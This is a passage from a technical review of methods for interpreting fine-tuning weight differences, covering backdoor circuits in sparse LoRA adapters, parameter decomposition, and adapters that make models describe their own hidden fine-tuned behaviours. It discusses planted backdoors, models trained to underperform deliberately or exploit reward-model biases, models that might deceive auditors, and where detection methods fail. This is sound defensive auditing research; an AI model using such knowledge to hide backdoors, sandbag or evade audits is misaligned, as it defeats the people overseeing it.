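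| Model and layers adapted | Circuit size, ordinary LoRA | Circuit size, TopKLoRA | Gain kept, ordinary LoRA | Gain kept, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b, one | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0% | 12% |
| gemma-2-2b, nine | 69.4% | 7.4% | 28% | 98% |
| gemma-2-2b, all | 41.2% | 3.4% | 102% | 103% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one | 96.9% | 68.0% | 1% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine | 90.7% | 22.7% | 32% | 103% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all | 58.3% | 9.7% | 104% | 102% |

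The nine-layer results are the most impressive. In gemma-2-2b, the TopKLoRA circuit had about 300 of 4,032 latents, compared with 2,800 for ordinary LoRA, and removing it eliminated the backdoor with little loss in performance. Gemma models trained without poisoned examples scored 3.14, only 0.08 above the models with the circuit removed. Removing 300 random latents left the backdoor working on essentially every prompt, so the effect was specific to the latents the search had found. Removing the circuit also worked on new prompts, where the backdoor phrase appeared at most three times in 4,000 for any adapter.

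Single-layer adapters did much worse. In gemma-2-2b, they kept a median of 12% of the gain, with individual seeds ranging from 0% to 93%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the circuit took up two thirds of the adapter. Only Qwen2.5-7B kept most of its instruction-following after losing a single-layer circuit, and that model has no ordinary LoRA baseline.

A shortage of latents doesn't fully explain this. A single-layer gemma adapter with 1,792 latents kept a median of 45% of its gain, while a nine-layer one with 2,016 kept 94%. The sufficiency test may be part of the reason, because it requires a circuit to produce the payload by itself. These base models hadn't learned to answer in a chat format, so the circuit may need some of the latents that make the model respond to instructions. Ablating it would then damage ordinary answers too. Stopping the backdoor required ablating at most 1.2–6.8% of the TopKLoRA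 adapter, depending on the model and layers, but the damage figures are all for the larger circuits that can also reproduce the backdoor.

### How much of this is due to sparsity

The circuit sizes don't quite support Masiak and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary LoRA spreads the backdoor over a large part of the adapter while TopKLoRA concentrates it. Suppose a single rank-one component carried the whole backdoor in an ordinary adapter. Mixing the units with a suitable M would spread that component over all 64 of them without changing the model, and a search that can only keep or remove whole units would have to keep nearly all of them. A circuit of 69.4% could therefore mean that the backdoor is spread out, or just that the units are a poor way to divide up the adapter.

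The paper doesn't compare against a fairer baseline, which would rewrite each ordinary adapter in terms of its singular components before starting the search. This rewriting takes almost no compute and leaves the model unchanged. The SVD has trouble with overlapping changes, but it might isolate a change like a backdoor with a fixed response well.

Masiak and colleagues report runs on gemma-2-2b that help separate the two explanations. They varied k while keeping 64 latents per matrix. At k = 64, TopK removes nothing, leaving only the ReLU, which is enough to stop the free mixing of units. For nine-layer adapters, the median circuit was 13.7% of the latents at k = 64, compared with 5.0% at k = 8. Most of the drop from 69.4% may therefore come from the ReLU, though these runs used an earlier version of the setup and aren't strictly comparable with the main results.

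TopK still helped. At k = 8 the search found a circuit in all six adapters, while with the ReLU alone it found one in two of the three nine-layer adapters and in none of the three single-layer ones. Removing the nine-layer circuit also did more damage with the ReLU alone, leaving 73% of the gain, compared with all of it at k = 8. Making the adapter even sparser didn't help, as the search succeeded in only one of three nine-layer adapters at k = 2. The ReLU itself creates some sparsity by setting negative latents to zero, so we can't tell from these runs exactly how much of the result is due to having fixed units and how much to having few active ones.

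### Planting the backdoor in known latents

A circuit that passes both tests might still miss the place where the model learned the backdoor. To check, Masiak and colleagues trained gemma models to learn the backdoor in a known place. They used gradient routing, which lets chosen training examples update only chosen weights. Examples with the trigger could change only the first d latents of each of the 63 adapted matrices, while ordinary examples could change all 64. Ablating these first d latents removed the backdoor on all 4,000 test prompts in every model, confirming that the backdoor depended on them.

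| Planted latents per matrix | Median circuit size | Share of circuit inside the planted set | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 98% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 50 | 80% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 100 | 39% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 75 | 42% | 1.6% |

These are medians of three models, or of two in the last row because the search failed on one. The search finds the right region. It has no built-in preference for the first eight latents of each matrix, since only 11% of the circuit fell there in models trained without routing. But when the planted set was narrow, more than half of the circuit lay outside it, among latents that had never been trained on an example with the trigger. So a latent can be in the circuit without having learned the backdoor, perhaps because it does something the backdoor relies on.

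In the sufficiency test, keeping only the full planted set preserved the backdoor in just two of the 11 models, although each of the 11 had a smaller subset of that set that was enough. When the researchers restored planted latents in order of importance, the backdoor reached nearly full strength within the first 10 to 30 and then weakened as they added more. Some planted latents evidently suppress the behaviour when the rest of the adapter is missing.

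Masiak and colleagues take this as a sign of redundancy, meaning that several circuits can do the same job. Redundant circuits can each pass the necessity test. For example, suppose latent T detects the trigger, and either P or Q can turn that signal into the payload. Keeping T and P is enough to run the backdoor, and removing both stops it, so the pair passes the test. T and Q pass for the same reason. P isn't necessary on its own, because Q can replace it.

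Something like this seems to occur in the single-layer gemma adapters. When the researchers made the search visit latents in random order, it still found valid circuits, but their median size rose from 22% to 61% of the adapter. Before the final step, which rounds circuits up to one of the listed sizes, two searches of the same adapter typically had in common only 7–23% of the latents that either kept, including a shared core of three to nine. An auditor who ran the search once would get a list of latents that can run the backdoor, but another run could give a mostly different list. The shared core is probably the best place to start looking for an explanation.

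### Locating a behaviour without explaining it

None of these experiments shows what any latent means. Masiak and colleagues say they treat latents as "uninterpreted nodes in a larger circuit". A latent in the circuit might detect the trigger tag, promote the word "HATE" or keep the model repeating itself, and the search would not distinguish between these roles. It could also respond to the trigger and to a dozen unrelated things. Ablating it would still help stop the backdoor, and the model's ordinary answers might hardly get worse if other latents could replace its other functions.

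Training can concentrate a model's circuits without making its individual neurons more monosemantic. Ranka, Pandere and Dsouza, in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, found this in vision transformers trained with an added loss that encourages related units to sit near one another. For SAEs, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared how interpretable different SAEs were with how useful they were for steering, and found a rank correlation of about 0.3. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

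TopKLoRA's latents could still turn out to be clear. Masiak and a different group of co-authors presented a preliminary version at a 2025 workshop, treating the latents like SAE features and reporting first results from automated interpretation. The 2026 paper mentions those results without giving scores. It also adds the ReLU to the design, so scores for the earlier latents might not apply to the new ones. For now, TopKLoRA's latents have no grades to compare with those of the reasoning adapter.

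The same GPT-5-mini procedure would work on the gemma adapters, with neurons from the same layers as a baseline. These adapters were trained mostly on ordinary instructions on many subjects, so the comparison should favour the adapter less than one based on mathematics and science problems. Grading the latents in the backdoor circuit separately from the rest would show whether they are any clearer. If they are not, a small circuit would be useful for removing a behaviour but little help in understanding it.

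Clear latents would also matter in practice, because the search scores latents by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, so the trigger must already be known. Masiak and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic in many cases, such as when a developer fine-tunes on data of unknown origin. That developer can choose TopKLoRA in advance but won't know which phrase to test, and would have to read through the latents looking for a suspicious one. A developer who knew the phrase could delete the examples that contain it and train again.

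## Splitting weights by what can be removed

Masiak and colleagues removed latents from an adapter to find the ones that ran a backdoor. Parameter decomposition uses removal earlier, to decide what the parts are. It looks for components that add up to the weights, such that we could remove most of the components on any given input without changing the output. Unlike TopKLoRA, which has to be chosen before training, it also works on finished models. Researchers have developed it on whole models, so nearly all the evidence so far is about W rather than ΔW.

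### Three requirements

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They start from the idea that a network needs only some of its machinery for any one input. If a single mechanism stores the fact that the sky is blue, deleting it should make no difference to questions about anything else. Let θ stand for all the model's weights and f(x; θ) for its output on input x. APD looks for components P₁, P₂ and so on that meet three requirements:

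```
 Faithfulness   Σ P_c = θ                        (sum over all components)
 Minimality     f(x; Σ P_c) ≈ f(x; θ)            (sum over a small set S(x))
 Simplicity     Σ rank(P_c,l) is small           (sum over S(x) and all matrices l)
```

S(x) is the set of components the model uses on input x, and P_c,l is the piece of component c that lies in matrix l. Without the simplicity requirement, the whole model would pass as a single component. The SVD gives components that are faithful and simple, but it is computed without using any inputs, so it can't account for minimality.

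### French and medicine again

These requirements don't force the components to be perpendicular. The French and medicine example, with its two equally strong parts a₁b₁ᵀ and a₂b₂ᵀ, shows why this helps. When a text is only French, the input is b₁, so the medical part outputs zero and removing it changes nothing. But both SVD components respond to French, so removing either one changes the output.

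| Text | Taught parts needed | SVD components needed |
|---|---|---|
| French only | 1 | 2 |
| Medical only | 1 | 2 |
| French and medical | 2 | 1 |

Minimality therefore favours the taught parts as long as most texts contain only one of the features. In the last row, the SVD needs fewer components because its smaller component reads b₁ − b₂, which cancels when both features are present. If a share q of the texts contain both, the taught parts need 1 + q components on average and the SVD needs 2 − q. So the components the method finds depend on the texts used, and minimality favours the mixed ones when more than half of the texts are both French and medical.

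Parameter decomposition can also return more components than the SVD. A matrix with two rows and five columns has at most two singular components, even if it stores five features in its two output dimensions. APD can give each feature its own component. Braun and colleagues found that it did so, with a small error, in Elhage and colleagues' toy model of superposition.

### From toy models to a language model

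APD was impractical for much larger models. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, list three problems with it. Every component is as large as the model, so 10,000 components for a model with 67 million weights would require storing 670 billion numbers. The user has to guess in advance how many components the model needs per input, and a wrong guess spoils the result. APD also chooses those components using gradients, which are often a poor guide to the effect of removing one.

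Their method, SPD, replaces the large components with rank-one pieces of single matrices, called subcomponents. It also trains a small network for each subcomponent to predict its causal importance g on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential). SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. An essential subcomponent always stays at full strength, while a removable one could end up anywhere between full strength and zero. Training rewards the altered model for matching the original's output, and penalises high values of g. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of its toy models, including two that were too hard for APD.

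Random removals proved too weak a test for language models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that when they trained with random removals alone, an adversary could choose removals of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that made the reconstruction worse than random. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore also trains against such an adversary.

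Every combination matters because a decomposition could otherwise reproduce the model perfectly on its training data while explaining nothing about it. It could have a separate component for each training text, which produces the right output for that text and is "important" only there. Testing every combination rules this out, because the other components interfere when they stay switched on.

In one real case, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost" in the prompt "The princess lost her crown". Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents for which removing all the others raises this probability to 0.895. But when an adversary chose which of the others to keep, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set of 150 subcomponents held up much better, at 0.443. The six can produce the answer, but the model also relies on many others to suppress alternatives. The backdoor circuits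 in TopKLoRA adapters could have the same weakness, since their sufficiency test also removes all the other latents at once.

### A model in about 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, which they had trained on general text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of which had a causal importance noticeably above zero. The model needed an average of 205 subcomponents per token.

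For comparison, the same matrices have 18,432 singular components, and the model has 12,288 neurons. VPD therefore used fewer pieces in total than the SVD would give, although it may have used more in some matrices.

| What stays in the model | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
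| Only those with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column gives the point in the original training run at which the model predicted text equally well. With only the important subcomponents, the model does about as well as it did 12% of the way through. Models improve quickly at first and then slowly, so a small loss in quality causes a large drop in this percentage. Bushnaq and colleagues cite 10% for GPT-4 with an SAE in place of a single layer's activations, though the two models may have had very different amounts of training for their size.

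### How clear the pieces are

To measure interpretability, Bushnaq and colleagues showed a language model several texts on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to pick out the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Subcomponents scored about as well as the latents of transcoders trained in the usual way, and better than those of transcoders trained, like VPD, to match the model's final output. The subcomponents scored much lower unless causal importances below 0.1 were ignored. Ignoring them seems fair, since dropping them barely affected the model's predictions.

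The experiment didn't include neurons, singular directions or SAE latents, so it doesn't show whether VPD's subcomponents are clearer than neurons.

The test also measures something different from the grades in Ward and colleagues' study. Those grades describe the texts that give a direction its highest readings, whereas VPD's scores describe the texts on which a separate network assigns a subcomponent high importance. One subcomponent in an attention matrix has high readings on most forms of "is" and similar verbs, but it usually matters only when "it" or "there" comes before them. Its readings suggest that it detects a class of verbs, while its importance scores suggest that it helps detect phrases such as "there is". The separate network receives activations from every layer and from later in the text, so some of the clarity may come from that network rather than from the subcomponent's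 own direction. Interference still affects the readings.

The causal evidence is better than for the reasoning adapter. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by strength and reserve the top ranks for those backed by an intervention and a measured change in behaviour. In the princess example, removing one subcomponent from the full model changed its top prediction from "her" to "his". Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the write direction of an emoticon subcomponent to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but a LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects, and they say they chose a task that suited their method.

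VPD was more accurate than transcoders with standard training for a given number of active pieces. Transcoders trained on the final output caught up and sometimes did better, raising the prediction loss by as little as 0.18, compared with 0.32–0.42 for VPD. But their performance depended on the exact conditions of their training. When the test changed whether each transcoder's input included errors from earlier ones, their increase in loss reached 1.6–3.5, while VPD's hardly changed.

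### Costs and failures

VPD takes a lot of compute. Based on the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues give, the network that predicts causal importance has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it helps explain. Training the decomposition took 400,000 steps and about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the model was trained on. Today's leading models are thousands of times larger, and decomposing one would probably require a larger prediction network too.

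The decomposition is also fragile when an adversary chooses what to remove. The removals shifted the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83 when the adversary had 20 steps to improve its choices, and by 25 when it had 160. A KL divergence of zero means the predictions didn't change.

Some of this fragility is unavoidable under superposition. Suppose 10,000 unused subcomponents each add either 0.001 or −0.001 to some output. They mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.1, but an adversary that removes only the negative ones raises it to about 5. To limit this, the researchers make the adversary remove the same subcomponents for every text in a batch, so that it can't adapt to the noise in each one. They don't know how much robustness is enough.

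A rank-one piece can also still have two meanings. If French and medical text both make the model write the same vector, a, the two parts add up to a single rank-one matrix, a(b₁ + b₂)ᵀ. Minimality gives no reason to split this matrix, since a text with either feature needs one piece whether or not it is split. VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a piece matters. The penalty for one piece that matters on 500 tokens is about 12% larger than the combined penalty for two that matter on 250 each.

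The penalty helps, but one subcomponent in the princess example still responds to both women's names and scientific writing. Before adding the penalty, Bushnaq and colleagues had noticed subcomponents that did one thing for positive readings and another for negative ones. This resembles the case Olah and colleagues raised, in which two features in opposite directions share one weight.

Different training runs also find different pieces. When the researchers matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart from another run, the average cosine was 0.28 for the whole rank-one matrix, compared with 0.01 before training. For write directions alone, it was 0.48, compared with 0.81 for standard single-layer transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If they are right, it is harder to call any one set of pieces the model's real mechanisms.

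It also weakens part of their evidence that VPD doesn't split features into ever narrower ones, as transcoders do. Only 2.7% of subcomponents had more than one close match in a decomposition with eight times the capacity, compared with 57% of latents for transcoders given a similar increase. But a close match meant a cosine above 0.5, and many subcomponents probably have no match that close. Better evidence is that the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as capacity grew eightfold.

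### Mechanisms that span several matrices

An APD component can include weights from every layer, so it could in principle capture the kind of coordinated change that Xu thinks matters most. To save memory, SPD and VPD use subcomponents that don't span layers. Bushnaq and colleagues recover mechanisms that do by grouping subcomponents that tend to be important on the same tokens. One group consists of three subcomponents, from attention matrices in two layers, that all respond to opening angle brackets such as "<".

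The grouping misses mechanisms whose pieces act on different tokens. In attention, for example, one piece often acts on the current token and another on the earlier token it attends to. The researchers didn't tune the grouping carefully and rarely used it, because most pieces were clear enough on their own. Skipping it is reasonable for labelling pieces, but a list of clear pieces could still fail to show how they work together.

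### From weights to weight differences

No published study seems to apply any of these methods to a weight difference. Bushnaq and colleagues mention the idea in one sentence as future work. The closest attempt is a blog post about a 13-billion-parameter model, bigsnarfdude (2026), *SVD and VPD*. It reports an SVD of the weight difference from instruction tuning, but its VPD run used the full fine-tuned weights. The run covered selected MLP matrices in five layers and stopped at step 11,800 of a planned 50,000. It also allowed only 128 subcomponents for matrices whose rank can be as high as 5,120, far too few to add up to the weights. The post interprets the results as evidence about what instruction tuning changed, but a decomposition of the full weights can't separate those changes from what was already in the base model.

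Decomposing both models separately and comparing the results wouldn't work well, because two runs on the same model already disagree so much. It makes more sense to hold the base weights fixed and split only the difference, so that the pieces uᵢvᵢᵀ sum to ΔW and

f(x; W_base + Σ mᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ) ≈ f(x; W_fine-tuned)

for every allowed choice of the multipliers mᵢ. Setting them all to 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting them all to 0 gives the base model. Removing a piece then means undoing part of the fine-tuning, which is the question we care about. Removing everything also leaves a working model, whereas removing all of W leaves nothing. Some combinations could still behave unlike either model, for example by keeping a hidden behaviour while undoing its concealment.

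Another option is to decompose the base model once and describe the fine-tune in terms of the resulting pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest this for single training steps, which might strengthen, weaken or modify existing pieces or create new ones. It would suit fine-tunes that mostly reuse what the base model has, but the base model would have to be fully decomposed first.

The choice of test inputs is a harder problem. On text where the two models make the same predictions, the method can mark every piece of ΔW as removable, so ordinary web text may reveal little. The fine-tuning data would show where the models differ, but if it is narrow, the same features tend to appear together in every example. If all of it is French medical text, minimality favors the mixed components, as in the last row of the French and medicine table. The inputs would have to include nonmedical French text and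 medical text in other languages, and choosing them requires some idea of what to separate.

Backdoors are the worst case. If no test input contains the trigger, the weights that implement the backdoor seem removable on every input, and nothing in the training would group them into a separate piece. The SVD avoids this problem because it uses no inputs.

A sensible first experiment would therefore use a LoRA adapter with a known backdoor in a small model. Researchers would already know the trigger, and the adapter's low rank would keep the number of pieces manageable, though they would still have to run the whole model to test each set of removals. They could then apply the same intruder test to the pieces, to the adapter's singular directions, and to the model's neurons.

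## Reading the whole difference without splitting it

An auditor may be able to learn what a fine-tune did without splitting ΔW into parts. Goel and colleagues keep ΔW whole and try to answer questions about how the fine-tuned model differs from its base, a task they call WeightDiffQA. Overlapping features and changes that span several matrices cause less trouble with this approach because nobody has to separate them.

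### Training a model to describe its own change

Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), begins with the answer. Goel and colleagues choose a change, such as a fondness for Harry Potter, and fine-tune a copy of the base model to have it. After thousands of repetitions they have models M₁ to Mₙ, each paired with a question qᵢ and a known answer yᵢ. They then train one more LoRA adapter, A, and add it to every one of these models. If Mᵢ ⊕ A stands for model i with the adapter added, the training loss is

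L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ log P(yᵢₜ | qᵢ, earlier tokens of yᵢ; Mᵢ ⊕ A)

where t runs over the tokens of the answer. The loss falls as the adapted models give more probability to each token of their correct answers, and only A changes during training. The adapter is the same for every model, and so is the question within each experiment, so the answers can only differ because the weight differences do.

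Each weight matrix in the adapted model is W_base + ΔWᵢ + ΔW_A. Because the order of addition doesn't matter, two descriptions of the method are equally good. Either the adapter makes a fine-tuned model describe itself, or it turns the base model into an interpreter that receives ΔWᵢ as input through its weights instead of the prompt.

### Naming a hidden topic

In the first test, each model was fine-tuned to bring up one topic, such as the NBA, only when a message began with "Your SEP code is" followed by the right three digits. On messages without the right code, training penalised any departure from the base model's predictions. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 of these models using rank-one adapters. They trained a rank-16 DIT adapter on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100 with the question "What topic were you trained on?" A language model scored each answer from 1 (unrelated)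 to 5 (practically the same topic). For example, the answer "Artistic Expression" scored 4 when the topic was "Art Exhibitions".

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the topic, no trigger | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 20 ordinary questions, no trigger | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| Ask for the topic, with the trigger | 3.28 | 4.09 |
| 20 ordinary questions, with the trigger | 4.73 | 4.62 |
| DIT, no trigger | 4.76 | 4.82 |

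DIT did about as well without the trigger as a fixed list of 20 questions did with it. A GPT-5.1 agent that could send 20 messages to both the base and the fine-tuned model did worse than the fixed list, and raising its limit to 100 messages didn't help much.

The training models were also cheap to make. Fine-tuning one copy of Qwen3-4B cost about 1.6 cents in computing time, and 1,165 models, costing about $19 in total, were enough to reach an average score of 4.73.

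Although every training trigger was a SEP code, the adapter still scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character at the start of the message and 4.58 when the character was at a random position. It therefore seems unlikely that the adapter succeeded just by imitating a SEP code internally. It also transferred to higher ranks, scoring between 4.54 and 4.79 on Qwen3-4B adapters of rank 2 to 64.

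Transfer to full fine-tuning was less consistent. The average score was 4.58 for Gemma3-4B but only 2.75 for Qwen3-4B, where 43 of the 100 answers got a 1 and 31 got a 5. The full rank of these differences may not be the only reason for Qwen's low score. The fully fine-tuned Qwen models scored just 1.88 when asked for their topic with the trigger, compared with 3.28 for the rank-one models, so the behaviour was harder to bring out. Goel and colleagues used a learning rate 100 times lower for full fine-tuning.

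### Headlines, and two failures

In the second test, the correct answer was a sentence instead of a topic. Goel and colleagues wrote 8,860 news headlines, generated 100 stories from each, and trained a rank-eight adapter on each set of stories. They spread the headline's content through each story so that no single sentence resembled the headline. A new DIT adapter had to report the headline for 100 held-out models, and it scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B.

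Asking the fine-tuned model for a short news story and having another model summarise the result is much simpler and came fairly close, scoring 3.65 and 4.11. But this method used the exact prompt from the fine-tuning data, which an auditor usually wouldn't have.

The wrong answers were as fluent as the right ones. For a headline about a successful campaign to remove armed officers from schools, the adapter generated an answer about a successful campaign to remove school uniforms. An auditor who didn't know the true headline would have no reason to doubt that answer.

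DIT's main failure was that adapters trained on one kind of change did poorly on the other. On Qwen3-4B, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models. The scores on Gemma3-4B were even lower. These scores are close to those from asking the models directly without an adapter. Goel and colleagues blame the small, uniform training sets and expect larger, more varied ones to help.

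DIT also failed to find triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained it to report the three digits of the SEP code instead of the topic, it got none of 100 right on any of five base models. They suggest that working back from a detector to the input it detects may be inherently harder than producing the behaviour the detector controls. But in the experiments by Petrowitsch and colleagues, the trigger often ranked first or second in the read directions of ΔW. The triggers were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but splitting the weight difference may reveal some things that asking the model doesn't.

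### More varied training

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether scale and variety would help. They applied the same basic method to Llama 3.3 70B, using hundreds of fine-tuned models rather than thousands, but covering many more kinds of behaviour, including backdoors, harmful roles and deliberate underperformance. They also added a second training stage that rewards accurate reports over invented ones. An investigator using their adapter found the hidden behaviour in 59% of attempts on AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

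The adapter also worked on a model trained to exploit 52 reward-model biases, like the one in the truncation experiment. Over 100 questions, the model admitted to 16 of the biases with the adapter and two without it. But it never mentioned trying to score well with reward models, which was the purpose behind all 52.

Training on more categories of behaviour helped less with unfamiliar models than with familiar ones. On Qwen3-14B, going from one category to seven raised the rate of correct reports on held-out behaviours from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then stopped improving.

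The adapter's reports also depend on its training set. When Shenoy and colleagues included models with benign roles in that set, the rate at which the Llama adapter reported misaligned traits in AuditBench models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They acknowledge a high rate of false reports, in which the adapter attributes behaviours from its training set to models that don't have them. For example, it described some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from two models that did underperform, and in 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that didn't. If one model in 20 underperforms, a single such answer raises the probability that a given model does so from 5% to only about 10%.

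The changes to be reported in all of these fine-tunes were intended. Unintended changes are harder to report, as Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They downloaded 213 public fine-tunes of two models, made for many purposes, and measured how much each one's willingness to comply with harmful requests had changed in 13 categories. They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category.

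For new Qwen3-14B fine-tunes in categories from the training set, a standard adapter was right 71.6% of the time, compared with 64.6% for always giving the most common training label. When the categories were also new, the adapter's accuracy fell to 47.0%, slightly below the 48.4% for always giving the same label. A redesigned adapter, which receives W_base·x and ΔW·x as separate inputs, reached 56.3%. This result supports Goel and colleagues' suspicion that DIT performed worse because it had no separate access to the base model. But a simple classifier trained on the model's activations did better than the redesigned adapter in some tests, so Yoshida and colleagues don't think classification alone shows a clear practical advantage for self-description.

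### Reading the weights without running them

DIT has to run the fine-tuned model, which may be a drawback if the model has learned to deceive its auditors. An alternative is to give the weight difference to a separate interpreter as data. The model card for one such interpreter, *LoRAcle*, describes compressing ΔW into "direction tokens" and inserting them into the internal state of an unmodified base model with its own interpreting adapter. *LoRAcles* trains the interpreter on adapters made from small sets of ordinary pretraining documents, teaching it to answer questions about those documents, so there is also no need to invent behaviours.

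The same ΔW can have many factorisations, which is a problem for such an interpreter. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) solves it by converting each adapter to a standard form based on its SVD before passing it to a transformer. The transformer can then predict what kind of task the adapter is for and how well the adapter performs. The singular components are used here only to write ΔW down consistently, so people don't need to be able to understand them.

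Recovering detailed content from weights alone is much harder. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct skill documents (written instructions for a type of task) from adapters that encode them. Their weight-reading encoder identified the right document among 237 candidates for all 37 test adapters, but the best writer that used only the weights recovered 22% of a document's key instructions. Running the adapted model with a small trained writer on top recovered 39–44%, which fell to 1.3–1.5% when they swapped in an adapter for a different skill.

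Those adapters came from a process that stores documents. When Swadha and colleagues used adapters trained only on answers that followed a document, the same writers recovered 1–2% of the instructions, even though the adapters clearly improved the model's performance on the relevant tasks. This resembles DIT's failure to transfer between topics and headlines, in that each reader had learned to interpret only one kind of weight difference.

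An agent can also write a good description without relying on the weights. Swadha and colleagues had an agent compare a base model with a version fine-tuned to play a text-based household game, then write instructions for the base model. The instructions raised its success rate from 25% to 58%. But when they gave the agent an adapter for an unrelated task, its instructions still raised the rate to 52%, and the difference between 52% and 58% was within the margin of error. A capable agent can work out most of how to play the game well without looking at the fine-tune. DIT's hidden-topic result is less open to this objection, because only ΔW distinguishes a model whose hidden topic is the NBA from one whose hidden topic is jazz documentaries.

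### Subtracting opposite fine-tunes

Another method, contrastive weight steering, uses the whole difference without any text. Researchers fine-tune one copy of a model towards a trait and another copy towards its opposite, then subtract the second copy's weights from the first's. They generate the training answers by prompting the model itself, for example to be sycophantic or to avoid sycophancy, and remove those prompts before fine-tuning.

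Suppose both fine-tunes learn some shared change s, such as the length and style of the answers, along with their own changes t₊ and t₋. Then

w = θ₊ − θ₋ = (s + t₊) − (s + t₋) = t₊ − t₋

where θ₊ and θ₋ are the full sets of weights. The base weights and the shared change both cancel. The shared part can be large. In adapters that a single network had generated for many different skills, Swadha and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.88 between the weight updates for two skills. Adapters trained separately are probably less alike, but this shows why an ordinary task vector could mostly reflect things that have nothing to do with the trait.

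Adding a multiple of w to a model's weights strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. The researchers compared this weight steering with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations. On sycophancy tests unlike the training data, weight steering was better at changing the content of answers and not just their tone. When the researchers steered models towards "evil", activation steering generalized less well than weight steering to multiple-choice questions about ethics, and the models' written reasoning more often disagreed with their final answers under activation steering.

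They also used only a narrow set of extremely harmful questions to try to restore refusals in a model trained never to refuse school mathematics problems. Weight steering made it refuse harmful questions phrased as mathematics problems, but activation steering with the same data did not. Mixing the harmful questions and refusals into the training data also generalised surprisingly well, so this case doesn't show that weight arithmetic was necessary.

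The same vector can serve as a monitor. If τ is the weight difference from some other fine-tune, with all its entries in one long list, the test is

cos(τ, w) = τ·w / (‖τ‖‖w‖)

A higher cosine means the fine-tune moved the weights more in the direction of the trait. The researchers computed "evil" vectors and compared them with fine-tunes on data that causes emergent misalignment and on control data. With a few odd exceptions, they could use the cosine to tell which fine-tunes had used the misaligning data, without needing a prompt that made the model misbehave.

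The researchers describe the approach as crude. They tested it on simple, controlled tasks, compared it with only a few alternatives, and checked for side effects mainly with narrow multiple-choice tests. It isn't clear how a developer should use a single, possibly unreliable score for how evil a fine-tuned model is. The vector may also capture only the kinds of misalignment that people already recognise, since people chose the trait and wrote the prompts. It would also miss misalignment that arises from a model's reasoning during a task if training had never pushed the weights towards a misaligned character.

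### From what changed to where it changed

Contrastive steering shows that a direction in weight space has an effect, and DIT can describe a change in words, but neither identifies a mechanism. DIT may not even decode the weights in detail. Goel and colleagues found that a rank-one DIT adapter named the topics of rank-one weight differences about as well as a rank-128 adapter. Shenoy and colleagues replaced the adapter with a single fixed vector, added at one layer of Qwen3-14B, and correct self-reports became 2.38 times as common as with no adapter. Because the vector is the same for every fine-tuned model, it contains no information about any particular ΔW. The fine-tuned model must therefore already compute much of the answer, and the vector only helps the model report it.

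This could also explain why DIT finds topics, which the fine-tuned model has learned to write about, but not triggers, which it has only learned to recognise.

Swadha and colleagues show that a habit still has to be located in the weights after it has been correctly described. They fine-tuned two models to play the household game with an arbitrary habit, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. An agent that compared each model with its base described the right habit in 10 of 12 attempts. The singular directions of ΔW did not help locate it, because the word "inventory" ranked just as high for a model without the habit. The researchers had to remove pieces of the update and let the model play. It followed the inventory rule in 92% of games with only the MLP changes and in 7% with only the attention changes.
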